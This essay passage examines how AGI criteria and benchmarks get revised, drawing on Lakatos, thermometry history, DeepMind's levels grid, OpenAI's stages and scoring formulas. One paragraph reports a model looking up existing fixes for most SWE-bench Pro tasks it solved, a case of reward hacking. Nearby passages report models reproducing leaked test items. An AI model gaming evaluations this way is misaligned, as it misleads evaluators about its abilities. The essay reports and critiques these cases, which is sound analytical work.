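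Lakatos judged the whole series of theories that a group of researchers puts forward. A series is progressive if each new version predicts something that the previous one didn't, and some of those predictions come true. It is degenerating if the new versions only explain away awkward results, for instance by giving a word a new meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* gives his example of each. Newton's theory allowed Edmond Halley to predict when a comet would return. Marxists, in Lakatos's view, made bold predictions that failed and then invented explanations.

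gus1365199 applies the distinction to AI. When Uranus strayed from its expected orbit, astronomers proposed an unseen planet, calculated where it had to be, and found Neptune. Earlier astronomers who put the Earth at the centre of the universe had kept adding small circles to the planets' paths, which fitted past observations but predicted nothing new. The essay counts the ARC-AGI versions as progressive because each one states in advance what success would look like. That meets half of Lakatos's standard. He also wanted some of the predictions to come true, and ARC Prize's expectation that machines would need far more exploration than people turned out to be wrong.

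However, a failed prediction doesn't make a revision dishonest. Mercury also strayed from its expected orbit, and astronomers again looked for an unseen planet. There wasn't one, and Einstein later explained the orbit without it. But the astronomers had said where to look, so other people could check the prediction and find that it was wrong.

### Telling an honest revision from an evasion

Bayes' rule and Lakatos's distinction suggest four checks that readers can apply to developers as well as critics.

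The reason for changing a criterion should hold whether or not a machine has met it. Deep Blue could not explain what checkmate was, which is a good reason to doubt that winning at chess shows general intelligence, and it would have been just as good if Kasparov had won. The argument "A machine did it, so it can't require intelligence" can be used only after a machine has succeeded. It helps to ask whether the person changing the criterion would have accepted the same objection a week before the result.

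A new criterion should apply to people as well as machines. Ned Block imagined a machine that could pass the Turing Test by looking up every reply in an enormous table. His objection to the test is fair because we'd make the same objection about a person who recited memorised answers in a language they didn't know. A critic who says a machine isn't generally intelligent because it has never had a great scientific idea would have to say the same of nearly everyone. Applying the same criterion can still lead to different conclusions about people and machines, as in Melanie Mitchell's objection to giving machines bar exams.

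A revision should also predict something new. A critic who thinks a machine passed by matching patterns should be able to name a related task that it will fail. In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), the computer scientist Toby Walsh said he'd eat his hat if nobody found trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and GPT-6 Astra can't. Walsh named a comparison group and took some risk of being wrong, but he didn't name a task or a deadline. Children can do so many things that a few odd failures would be enough to prove him right.

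Lastly, anyone who revises a criterion should say what result would settle the matter next time. Lakatos attributes a version of this demand to Karl Popper, who thought intellectual honesty meant specifying when you would give up your position. Lakatos considered the demand too strict for scientific theories. He thought astronomers were right to keep Newton's theory for decades even though it couldn't fully account for Mercury's orbit. He also allowed that a degenerating line of research might recover, so his standard sets no date by which people pursuing one must concede.

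Scientists can work without such a date, but someone has to decide whether a public claim that AGI has or hasn't arrived is true. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* therefore calls for a definition that lets independent, competent evaluators decide whether a given system has met it, and that parties with a stake in the answer can't easily control. A critic may replace a bad test but should specify the next one. Davis and his co-authors had good evidence against the Winograd schemas and did badly only on this last check.

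### How thermometers and temperature corrected each other

The demand for independent evidence may seem impossible to meet if nobody can tell without a test which systems are intelligent. In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), the philosopher Hasok Chang identifies the same circular problem in the history of thermometers. As Granados Mateo explains in *How scientists made temperature measurable*, you need a thermometer you can trust to choose a liquid that expands evenly as it warms, but you can't trust a thermometer until you know that its liquid expands evenly.

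The choice of liquid made a big difference. NYU's lecture notes on the book *Inventing Temperature* compare three thermometers that agree at the freezing and boiling points of water. When the mercury thermometer reads 50°C, the alcohol one reads 44°C and the water one reads 26°C.

In the nineteenth century, the French experimenter Victor Regnault stopped asking which thermometer was correct and instead tested whether thermometers of the same kind still agreed when he changed something that shouldn't matter. He could do this without knowing the true temperature. Mercury thermometers made of different kinds of glass differed by more than 5°C at high temperatures, while air thermometers stayed within about 0.3°C of each other, even when he filled them with air of different densities. This didn't prove that air thermometers were right, but it was a good reason to prefer them.

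Chang calls this kind of progress epistemic iteration. Researchers start from a standard they know to be imperfect, use it to build a better one, and use the better one to correct the first. In an example from NYU's notes, people first judged crude instruments by what felt hot or cold, and later used those instruments to find where sensation was mistaken.

Chang's history supports the critics' right to revise their criteria, since scientists changed both their instruments and their idea of temperature as they measured. But many critics leave out that the instruments also corrected people's sense of hot and cold, as well as being corrected by it. A critic who always lets the feeling that a machine isn't intelligent overrule the tests will learn nothing from either.

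Scientists eventually got different thermometers to agree closely, but tests of general intelligence might never do so. If well-made tests keep giving contradictory results for the same system, it may be sensible to conclude that "general intelligence" isn't a single quantity, which would be a reason to stop arguing about how high to set the bar.

### Leaked questions and practised tests

Evaluators can also apply Regnault's method to benchmarks by changing a detail that shouldn't matter to a system with the ability being tested, then checking whether the score holds. The score can fall because the developer trained the model on the test questions, or because the developer optimised it for the test without using the questions. Either problem is a reason to revise the criterion, regardless of anyone's theory of intelligence.

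Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, measured the first fault in four language models. They gave each model some solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out the test's next questions in order, with the correct answers. It also reproduced a typo, "examble", from one programming benchmark. The researchers counted a question as leaked only if the model wrote all of it, including any answer options and the official answer. By that rule, 80% of the GSM8K test had leaked.

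They then recalculated the scores with every leaked question marked wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.17 to 68.55, taking it from first to last among the four models. A DeepSeek model lost only about 1.5 points.

The lower number isn't ERNIE's true ability either, because it gives no credit for leaked questions that the model could have answered anyway. On the programming benchmark HumanEval, this scoring method cut the score from 100% to under 4%, which surely understates how well ERNIE can program. The leak is a reason to withdraw the old claim, but the model's real ability remains unknown until someone writes new questions.

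To test for the second fault, Qin and colleagues used 89 programming tasks, each in its original form and a slightly modified one. Kimi K3.1 Pro, another Chinese model, solved 83.8% of the originals but 68.0% of the modified tasks. Some of the drop may have come from changes that made the tasks harder. Still, the model solved most of the modified tasks, so practice probably exaggerated a real ability.

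Developers revise tests for these reasons too. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on a benchmark of real software bugs. All the leading models it examined could reproduce details of some tasks or their solutions. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a setting the task never mentioned, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the setting from the software's release notes. OpenAI compared this to giving students the exam questions in advance, so it was applying a rule we already apply to people.

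Its check of the grading was more one-sided. Engineers reviewed 138 tasks that an older model often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, such as tests that rejected correct solutions. Reviewing only failures reveals mistakes that made the score too low, but not wrong solutions that the tests accepted. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), people who maintain such software reviewed solutions that had passed and would have rejected many of them.

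OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but it also had problems. Jain reports in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* that Anthropic's Opus 4.8 Max looked up the existing fix, instead of working it out, in 63% of the tasks it solved there. Jain works for Cursor, which sells a programming tool. When Cursor blocked access to the internet and to the projects' history, the model's score fell sharply.

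*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that contamination "can rarely be ruled out", which weakens the inference from a high score to an ability. This is true, but a critic could say it about any pass on a public test without examining the model. Qin and colleagues found that leaks accounted for far more of one model's score than of another's, so critics should examine each model before dismissing its score. The argument also doesn't apply when a machine solves a mathematical problem that nobody had solved before, because there was no answer to leak.

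Critics of a test can sometimes keep part of it. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) points out that easy questions are more likely to appear in training data than hard ones that specialists wrote under controlled conditions. An evaluator could count only those hard questions, which would change the criterion less than replacing the test.

### Why disagreement grows as AGI gets closer

People sometimes change what they mean by AGI without having discovered anything new about a test. In June 2026 the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving compared progress towards AGI to a drive to a region with vague borders. The closer the travellers get, the more they disagree about where the region begins.

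A post on the forum LessWrong, *Disagreement on AGI suggests it's near*, had made a similar comparison in January 2025. Friends who live far from New York can easily agree to take a holiday there. As the trip approaches, they find that some meant the state and others the city, or that one wants to see Brooklyn and another a Broadway show. None of them has changed their mind, because the question hadn't come up before.

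The AI policy researcher Helen Toner explains why this happened with AGI. If machines had improved evenly, they might have met most definitions at about the same time, and the differences between them wouldn't have mattered much. But machines became very good at some things and stayed poor at others, so they now meet some definitions and fall well short of others.

The LessWrong post goes further and treats the disagreement as a sign that AGI is near. One commenter replied sarcastically that the second coming of Christ must be near too, since people also disagree heavily about that. The objection is fair, because disagreement is evidence that AGI is near only if people would disagree less when it was far away. Gubrud and Goertzel's circle already meant different things by "AGI" when no machine was close to either meaning. A rise in disagreement is slightly better evidence, but it could also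 come from more people joining the argument, many of them with money at stake.

Irving's comparison excuses people who spoke only loosely of "human-level AI" and realized, on seeing a real machine, that they meant something more specific. People who set an exact test in advance, as the designers of the Winograd Schema Challenge did, don't have that excuse. They can still change their minds, but they should publicly explain why. The comparison also doesn't support a company that claims human-level AI at the first sign of it. If the threshold is vague, that claim is as doubtful as a critic's insistence that AI is still far from reaching it.

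Toner would rather name specific milestones than argue about where AGI begins. She suggests several, such as AI that does all AI research by itself and AI that no longer needs people to supply its energy and chips. AI could reach either milestone without anyone having decided what AGI means.

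## How do staged levels of general intelligence change what can be claimed?

People who disagree about where AGI begins might still agree on how far a system has progressed. When AGI is defined by a single threshold, people restart the argument with every new system over whether it has crossed. A scale lets a developer claim partial progress, which a critic can accept without conceding that the system is AGI. Researchers and companies have proposed several such scales since 2023. They help, but a system's level can change even when the system hasn't, because each scale depends on choices about tasks, comparison groups and scoring.

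### Google DeepMind's grid

In *Levels of AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) reviewed nine definitions of AGI and guessed that 100 experts would give 100 related but different ones. Their solution, borrowed from the car industry's levels of self-driving technology, was a grid that grades performance and generality separately. They filled it in with systems from 2023 and earlier.

| Level | Performance | Narrow examples | General examples |
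|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | – | Calculator | People doing online piecework |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Watson | None yet |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None yet |
| 4: Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
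| 5: Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None yet |

From level 2 up, the percentiles refer only to adults who have the skill. For example, a system's English writing is compared with the writing of people who are literate and fluent in English. A general system is rated at the level it reaches on most non-physical tasks, though it may do better on some. The chatbots of 2023 were Competent at short essays and simple programming but only Emerging at mathematics and getting facts right, so Morris and colleagues called them "Emerging AGI".

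Older definitions of AGI fit into the grid at different levels. Morris and colleagues put Agüera y Arcas's view that language models are already AGI at Emerging, Legg's definition at Competent, and the OpenAI charter's definition, outperforming humans at most economically valuable work, at Virtuoso. People who had seemed to disagree could therefore all be right about the same machine. In *Import AI 348*, Clark (2023) hoped that the next time people tried to define AGI in policy, someone could point them to the paper and move on to what to do about AGI.

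A separate scale covers autonomy. At level 0, a person does everything. At levels 1 to 5, AI is successively a tool for small sub-tasks, a consultant that takes on a substantial role when asked, an equal collaborator, an expert that leads while a person guides it, and an agent that works alone. More capable systems make the higher levels possible, but people may choose a lower one for safety or because they enjoy doing the work. *The Autonomous Agency Scale* (2026) objects that these levels describe how people deploy a system and leave out how far it can direct itself. Morris and colleagues intended this. Because the levels describe deployment, a company can't show that its model is more intelligent by giving it more freedom.

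### What the grid leaves open

Morris and colleagues didn't propose a test, and they left open which tasks count towards generality, whether some are compulsory, and how many a system must pass. In the main text, they say a system can be assumed to have reached a level if it passes the majority of a future benchmark's tasks at that level. In a footnote, they expect the required share to be "a very high percentage", though probably not 100%. A system that passed 60% of the tasks at the Competent level would be Competent AGI by the first standard but probably not by the second.

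Morris and colleagues also wrote that finding several tasks that people can typically do and a system can't is enough to show that the system hasn't reached a level. But a system can pass most of a large benchmark and still fail several ordinary tasks. It would then meet both the rule for passing and the rule for failing, so a developer and a critic could each quote the rule that supported their view. The researchers expected the remaining failures to become too unusual to matter as testers added tasks, but they didn't say when testers could stop.

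The generality dimension has only two columns, narrow and general. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, proposed grading generality too. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), they criticised the grid for treating generality as all or nothing. The objection is serious because the two columns put a yes-or-no line back into a scale meant to avoid one. A system that gradually learns more kinds of task must at some point jump from narrow to general.

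*Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) includes the grid among definitions that start from seemingly neutral goals, such as giving researchers a common language. Some of the grid's choices are not neutral. Leaving out physical tasks, whatever the reason, makes every level easier for a language model to reach. A calculator beats everyone at arithmetic, so by performance alone it would be Superhuman Narrow AI, but Morris and colleagues put it in the bottom row, "No AI". They had argued for judging systems by what they can do, not how they do it, but they seem to have made an exception for the calculator because it no longer impresses people.

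### OpenAI's five stages

In July 2024, Bloomberg reported on a scale that OpenAI had shown its employees. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) lists the five stages from the company document:

1. Chatbots, which can hold a conversation.
2. Reasoners, which solve problems at a human level.
3. Agents, which can take actions.
4. Innovators, which can aid in invention.
5. Organizations, which can do the work of an organisation.

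PYMNTS adds that a Reasoner should match someone with a doctorate and that an Agent should be able to act on a user's behalf for several days. OpenAI placed itself at stage 1 and thought it was close to stage 2.

Morris and colleagues treated performance, generality and autonomy separately, while OpenAI combined them in a single scale. Stage 2 is mostly about performance, stage 3 about autonomy, and stage 4 about a kind of task, aiding invention. A system needn't meet the stages in order. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, arguably meets stage 4 because it aids invention, but not stage 1, because it can't hold a conversation. Only stage 2 has a clear human comparison group. Stage 5 goes beyond human level in the ordinary sense, because no single person can do the work of a large organisation.

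In *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, Goldman (2024) noticed that AGI isn't on the list of stages. It might begin at stage 4, stage 5, or a later stage that OpenAI hadn't announced. Goldman suspected that the vagueness was useful, since being on the verge of stage 2 suggested that the company was neither lagging behind nor leaping ahead. Quartz reported that OpenAI's leaders can also change the stages after hearing from employees, investors and the board. Investors and employees usually gain when a company reports progress, so they are poor judges of where the next stage should begin.

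### Ten faculties in place of one level

Google DeepMind returned to the problem of measurement in March 2026, when *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) divided intelligence into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring your own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

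Evaluators would give the system private tasks for each faculty and have an independent party check the tasks and results. They would give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults who had at least finished secondary school. The resulting profile would show the percentage of people the system outperforms in each faculty. Burnell and colleagues say a system above the median in all ten faculties would be likely to do well in many real-world situations. They think even a system at the 99th percentile in all ten would need further scrutiny, because no sample of tasks covers everything people can do.

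Legg and Morris worked on both Google DeepMind papers, but the 2023 grid compares a programming system with people who can program, while the 2026 framework compares it with adults in general. Suppose one adult in twenty can program. A machine as good as the median programmer would be rated only Competent on the grid, but it would outperform 97.5% of all adults. Burnell and colleagues describe their sample openly and want to test basic faculties more than trades, so this isn't a hidden lowering of the bar. But a company could make the same machine sound average or exceptional by choosing which framework to cite.

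So far the framework is mostly a plan. The paper's profiles are of hypothetical systems, and Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in the available tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced a public contest to build the missing tests. *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* (吴, 2026) puts the prizes at $200,000.

### A score out of 100

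Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, went further and published scores. They defined AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Their scoring covers ten abilities, each worth ten points, taken from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which underlies most modern IQ tests.

| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
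| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Both models scored zero for storing memories, meaning that neither could keep learning from its experience. Developers work around this by letting a model reread a very long record of what has happened so far. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "capability contortion", a strength that hides a weakness, and they expect it to fail on work that takes days or weeks.

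Each ability is capped at ten points, and GPT-5 already has full marks in mathematics, so a later model that solved famous open problems would score the same in that subject. The cap is reasonable for a measure of breadth, but it means that a developer and a critic could disagree about whether the same total represents a revolution or no change at all.

The total score also depends on who grades the system. Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks and give sample questions, but they let graders use whatever tests are best at the time and expect their scores to differ. Burnell and colleagues complain that earlier efforts, including that of Hendrycks and colleagues, lack robust comparisons with human performance.

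### How the scoring rule decides the answer

Suppose a system scores 90% on eight abilities and 10% on the other two. There are several ways to turn these into one number:

arithmetic mean = (8 × 90 + 2 × 10) / 10 = 74%

geometric mean = (90⁸ × 10²)^(1/10) ≈ 58%

minimum = 10%

If someone had set the bar for AGI at 70%, this system would qualify under the arithmetic mean but fall well short under the other two rules. Hendrycks and colleagues avoid part of this problem by requiring 100%. All three rules give 100% only when every ability is at 100%, so the choice of rule would not affect whether a system counts as AGI. It would still affect how close a system appears to be, which is what most headlines report.

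Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that the arithmetic mean lets a very strong ability make up for a missing one. In people, reasoning depends on working memory and learning depends on long-term memory, so a total failure in one ability should impair the others. Hendrycks and colleagues accept some of this. They warn that their total score could be misleading, because a system that scored 90% but had no long-term memory would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the full profile of ability scores.

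Fourati's alternative uses a family of averages with an adjustable exponent p:

score(p) = (average of each ability's score raised to the power p)^(1/p)

At p = 1 this is the arithmetic mean. As p falls towards 0 it approaches the geometric mean, and at p = −1 it is the harmonic mean, which gives low scores even more weight. Fourati averages the results over the range from −1 to 1. GPT-4's score drops from 27% to 7%, and GPT-5's drops from 58% (in Fourati's version) to 24%.

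The strict score also has a weakness, because a single zero makes the geometric mean zero however high the other scores are. Fourati replaces zeros with about a millionth of full marks to avoid this, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%. Replacing them with 1% instead would raise the geometric mean to about 39% and the overall score to about 36%. Much of the fall from 58% to 24% therefore comes from how the formula treats a single zero.

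It would also exaggerate the next improvement. Fourati imagines a successor identical to GPT-5 except that its score for storing memories rises from 0% to 30%. The arithmetic mean would go up by three points, while Fourati's score would go from 24% to about 55%. A developer who had opposed the strict rule might then start to favor it.

Fourati also argues that 24% is close to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, where its best version scored about 18%. This comparison is weak support because the two percentages measure different things, and later models nearly saturated ARC-AGI-2 within months.

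A good rule should also give sensible results for people. A deaf mathematician would score very low on auditory processing, so by the minimum rule she would have almost no general intelligence, which is absurd. She would score much higher under the arithmetic mean, but she still couldn't reach the 100% that Hendrycks and colleagues require. A missing ability matters when it stops a person or machine from doing the other things we care about, and no single average can measure that. A machine that forgets each customer by the next day probably has a gap of this kind.

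### Which people set the level

Legg complained in 2023 that some people wanted a bar most humans would fail, and Marcus replied that nobody wants a calculator merely better than the average person. They were arguing about one comparison group, but even an average bar is hard to pass when it applies to ten abilities. If people's scores on the ten were unrelated, only about one person in 1,000 would be above the median in all of them. But people who do well on one tend to do well on others, and if every pair of abilities had a correlation of 0.5, about one person in eleven would be above the median in all ten. So a machine that is "typical" in every ability is more evenly capable than most people.

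This supports Legg's complaint more than he may have intended. Hendrycks and colleagues admit that a score of 100% represents someone who has mastered everything tested, which takes more than a college degree. The sample questions cover the shape of a sulfur tetrafluoride molecule and the role of Iran's Guardian Council, and many well-educated adults would get both wrong.

Marcus recalled offering Elon Musk a bet on five tasks, only three of which ordinary people could do. He never claimed that the average person would pass all five. Morris and colleagues list the tasks: understanding a film, understanding a novel, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, writing a bug-free 10,000-line program, and translating mathematical proofs into symbolic form. The last two are presumably the ones most people can't do. Marcus said that everyone at the time assumed AGI meant more than beating ordinary humans.

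Marcus's calculator example is about reliability, which percentiles can hide. A clerk might make a hundred small slips in a thousand forms, while a machine makes only ten mistakes, each of which sends someone's pension to a stranger. The machine has the better score, but most offices would keep the clerk. Marcus is right that a buyer should care about this. But "right every time" is too strict a definition of human-level capability, because no human meets it. His earlier wording, reliability "comparable to (or beyond) human intelligence", is fairer.

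Marcus also co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*, which gives only four of its 100 points to avoiding made-up facts. A system that constantly invented facts could score 96%. It still wouldn't be AGI by that definition, but the score would make his main objection seem minor.

Legg has since distinguished minimal AGI from full AGI. In The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, he describes minimal AGI as an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. Full AGI could do everything human minds can do, including developing new scientific theories and composing symphonies, and he expected it three to six years after minimal AGI. Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* reports that on 25 November 2026 he put the chance of minimal AGI before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%.

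Demis Hassabis, who founded DeepMind with Legg, uses "AGI" for something closer to Legg's full version. Kanchwala's *'It's Soon'* reports that Hassabis expects it within two to three years and has proposed an "Einstein Test" for it. Someone who read only that both men expect AGI soon would miss that they mean different things by the term.

A stricter comparison group can also come with a much later forecast. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) describes a panel of experts and experienced forecasters who were asked when AI would beat the top 10% of experts at 90% of non-physical work, for no more than five times the human cost. Their median date was 2050. Hassabis also sets a high bar but expects AGI within three years, so the definition can't explain the whole gap, and the panel must also have expected slower progress than he does.

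### Where GPT-6 Astra would go

GPT-6 Astra is hard to place on any of these scales. On DeepMind's grid, it is clearly above Emerging at many tasks, and its near-perfect FrontierMath score would put its mathematics at Virtuoso or higher. It is harder to say whether it is Competent across most tasks. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) collects its results, which include 72.6% on a test of operating a computer and 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of office workflows. These are percentages of tasks, not human percentiles, so nobody can place Astra on the grid without knowing how skilled adults do on the same tasks. Its 41.4% might be better than most office workers would score, or much worse. Without that comparison, Competent AGI is only a reasonable guess.

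On OpenAI's own ladder, Astra looks like at least an Agent. *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) describes it working across browsers, spreadsheets and desktop programs and completing jobs with many steps, but this doesn't establish that it can work for several days, as stage 3 requires. Astra may also count as an Innovator, depending on how the term is defined. OpenAI reported that a more capable internal model had produced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and that Astra had then formalised and verified it. That is probably enough if an Innovator only has to aid in invention, but not if it has to make the discovery itself, because the other model produced the solution.

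Users decide where a system falls on the autonomy scale. Someone can use Astra as a tool by asking it to correct a paragraph, or give it more autonomy by handing it a whole job.

The ten-faculty framework would need results that AGI Society's comparison doesn't supply, as the comparison notes that some proposed dimensions of intelligence haven't been directly tested on Astra. The ARC-AGI-3 results are good evidence about learning and planning in unfamiliar games, but not about social cognition. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, which favours the higher of Astra's two scores. They admit that this is like deciding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator.

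For minimal AGI, Legg's November forecast implies that he didn't think any system had reached it yet, nearly three months after Astra's launch.

Hendrycks and colleagues haven't given Astra a score. In August 2026 their project page still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) used their old table in November. Astra would surely beat GPT-5's 57%, but its score for long-term memory storage is hard to predict. The harness behind Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 looks more like a "capability contortion", their term for using strengths in one area to make up for weaknesses in another, than the lasting memory they have in mind.

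### Announcing AGI from the lowest rung

The best evidence that levels can restrain a company is that Google DeepMind's researchers put Google's own chatbot, Bard, on the lowest general level, beside ChatGPT. They could easily have defined the levels so that Bard ranked higher. A definition with a single threshold would have pushed them to say either that Bard was AGI or that it wasn't.

The table by Morris and colleagues has a level called "Emerging AGI", which a system can reach even if it is no better than an unskilled person at most tasks. A company could therefore have quoted the table in 2023 and truthfully announced that such a chatbot was a form of AGI. "Minimal AGI" has the same problem, because headline writers tend to drop the adjective. The table would be safer if it used "AGI" only from the Competent level up, where Morris and colleagues think most older definitions belong.

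As *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* points out, levels make it harder to move the goalposts all at once, but the grid has no fixed procedure for revising the levels or choosing benchmarks, and those decisions remain linked to the laboratory that wrote the grid. A company could therefore keep the names of the levels and make the tasks easier.

The levels also limit only the claims of people who use them. Greg Brockman welcomed the public to "the AGI era" and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived, but AGI Society found that neither had named a definition, a test or a threshold. Brockman could have meant Emerging AGI on DeepMind's grid, which ChatGPT had reached three years earlier, or AGI as OpenAI's charter defines it, which corresponds to the grid's Virtuoso level. That level requires performance at the 99th percentile of skilled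 adults on most cognitive tasks.

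## Have developers changed their own definitions of AGI?

OpenAI has described AGI in several ways, although it has never withdrawn the definition it published in 2018. Some of the later descriptions set a higher standard than the original and others set a different one, whereas critics would expect each to be easier to meet. The clearest case of a lowered bar comes from Jensen Huang of Nvidia. OpenAI also wrote a definition of AGI into its contract with Microsoft, under which declaring AGI too early or too late would have cost one of the companies money.

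### OpenAI's definitions from 2018 to 2023

In its April 2018 charter, OpenAI defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is demanding, because the system has to work largely by itself and do better than people, not just as well. But OpenAI didn't name the comparison group or explain how to measure "most". Suppose desk jobs take up 40% of working hours and earn 60% of wages. A machine that outperformed people only at desk jobs would pass if we counted wages and fail if we counted hours. The charter doesn't exclude physical work, so a strict reader could also require the system to do jobs like bricklaying.

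Fifteen months later, Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI. In the announcement (OpenAI, 2019), Greg Brockman described an AGI as "capable of mastering a field of study to the world-expert level", and of mastering more fields than any one human. He compared it to a tool with the combined skills of Curie, Turing and Bach. This set a higher bar, since a machine could outperform ordinary workers at most jobs without being a world expert in anything.

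The two companies' contract, however, used the charter's wording almost unchanged, *The Verge* reported in *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed*, after the 36-page document became an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. OpenAI was therefore using a higher bar in public than in its agreement with its investor. Brockman may have been describing a hope rather than giving the kind of definition the lawyers needed.

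OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) defined AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which no longer mentioned autonomy or paid work. It's hard to say whether this raised or lowered the bar, because a machine might be smarter than people and still be unable to do a job if it can't remember the previous day.

Rebecca Johnson, an AI evaluation expert at the University of Sydney, criticised both wordings in Information Age. She asked which humans "smarter than humans" referred to, smarter at what, and with what tools. She also said that what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what societies choose to reward. That means the charter's bar could rise without a change in its wording. If machines take over translation and its price collapses, translation becomes a smaller part of economically valuable work, and the jobs machines can't do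 become a larger part.

OpenAI has kept both versions, so anyone who wants to hold it to its definition first has to choose one. The charter is still on the company's website, while OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses the 2023 wording.

### What Altman has said about the word

In 2023 Altman made the common complaint that critics keep raising the bar for AGI. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says ChatGPT would have passed for an AGI*, he said "a lot of people" would have accepted a system like GPT-4 as AGI ten years earlier, but now saw it as a nice little chatbot.

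By December 2024 Sam Altman was playing down AGI, guessing that it would arrive sooner than most people thought and "matter much less". In *Sam Altman lowers the bar for AGI*, Heath contrasted this with OpenAI's earlier claim that AGI could "elevate humanity". The headline is slightly unfair, because Altman hadn't named a criterion to lower, and OpenAI had already written in 2023 that the first AGI would be just a point on a continuum. But it is hard to see how machines that outperform people at most paid work could matter so little. Either Altman expected businesses to adopt them slowly, or he was using "AGI" to mean something weaker than the charter's definition.

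In January 2025, Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI knew how to build AGI "as we have traditionally understood it", Fortune (2025) reported. OpenAI had published at least three descriptions of AGI by then, so it was unclear which one he meant. In an interview published the same month, he called AGI "a very sloppy term" and said that for each of OpenAI's five stages, you could find people who would call it AGI, according to PYMNTS's *Sam Altman*.

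Altman grew increasingly dismissive of the term AGI. In August 2025, when CNBC asked him about GPT-5, he said that AGI was "not a super useful term" (Newsio, 2025). *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift* (Goldman, 2025) described a wider decline in talk of AGI, which the industry had discussed constantly only months before. In December Altman said that AGI had gone "whooshing by", according to Windows Central. On the Sources podcast in September 2026 he called it "an irrelevant marketing term", though he also thought AGI was "sort of" here, or at least close.

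Altman's position had moved close to that of one of OpenAI's early critics. In 2023 the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa responded to *Planning for AGI and beyond* by calling AGI "a sci-fi marketing ploy", as Futurism reported. But Giansiracusa advised against tossing the term around, and Altman kept using it. According to Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026), Altman told customers at a preview of GPT-6 Astra that he expected the model to invent new things in a way that matters. He called this "a very AGI-like thing", although the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter doesn't mention invention.

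Most of these remarks weaken the old criterion without replacing it. OpenAI's chief executive considers AGI undefined, so the company can neither fail to reach it nor very convincingly claim to have reached it.

### New tests and the turn to superintelligence

OpenAI has also proposed a goal that would be easier to check. In late 2025 Altman and the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said they wanted to develop a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028. They said they would define what that meant rather than try to "satisfy everyone with a definition of AGI". The new goal has a deadline, but it replaced the earlier test with a narrower one, since a machine might do AI research well and most other work badly. The Decoder objected that Altman could now choose whatever performance goal he liked, and that nobody knew whether such a researcher would count as AGI.

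*We now have an AI research intern* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman announced on 29 September 2026 that OpenAI had reached an easier version of the goal. "Intern" is a loose standard, because some interns contribute to a discovery and others mostly clean data.

OpenAI's other new goal is superintelligence. Its *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) used the word to mean systems "dramatically more capable than even AGI". The distinction had blurred two years later, when Sam Altman said in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman About DevDay* that the company was trying to build "very capable AI, AGI, superintelligence", as though the terms were roughly interchangeable.

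The change also appears in the company's statements of principle. The charter mentions AGI 12 times, by Index.vn's count. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) mentions it twice and doesn't define it.

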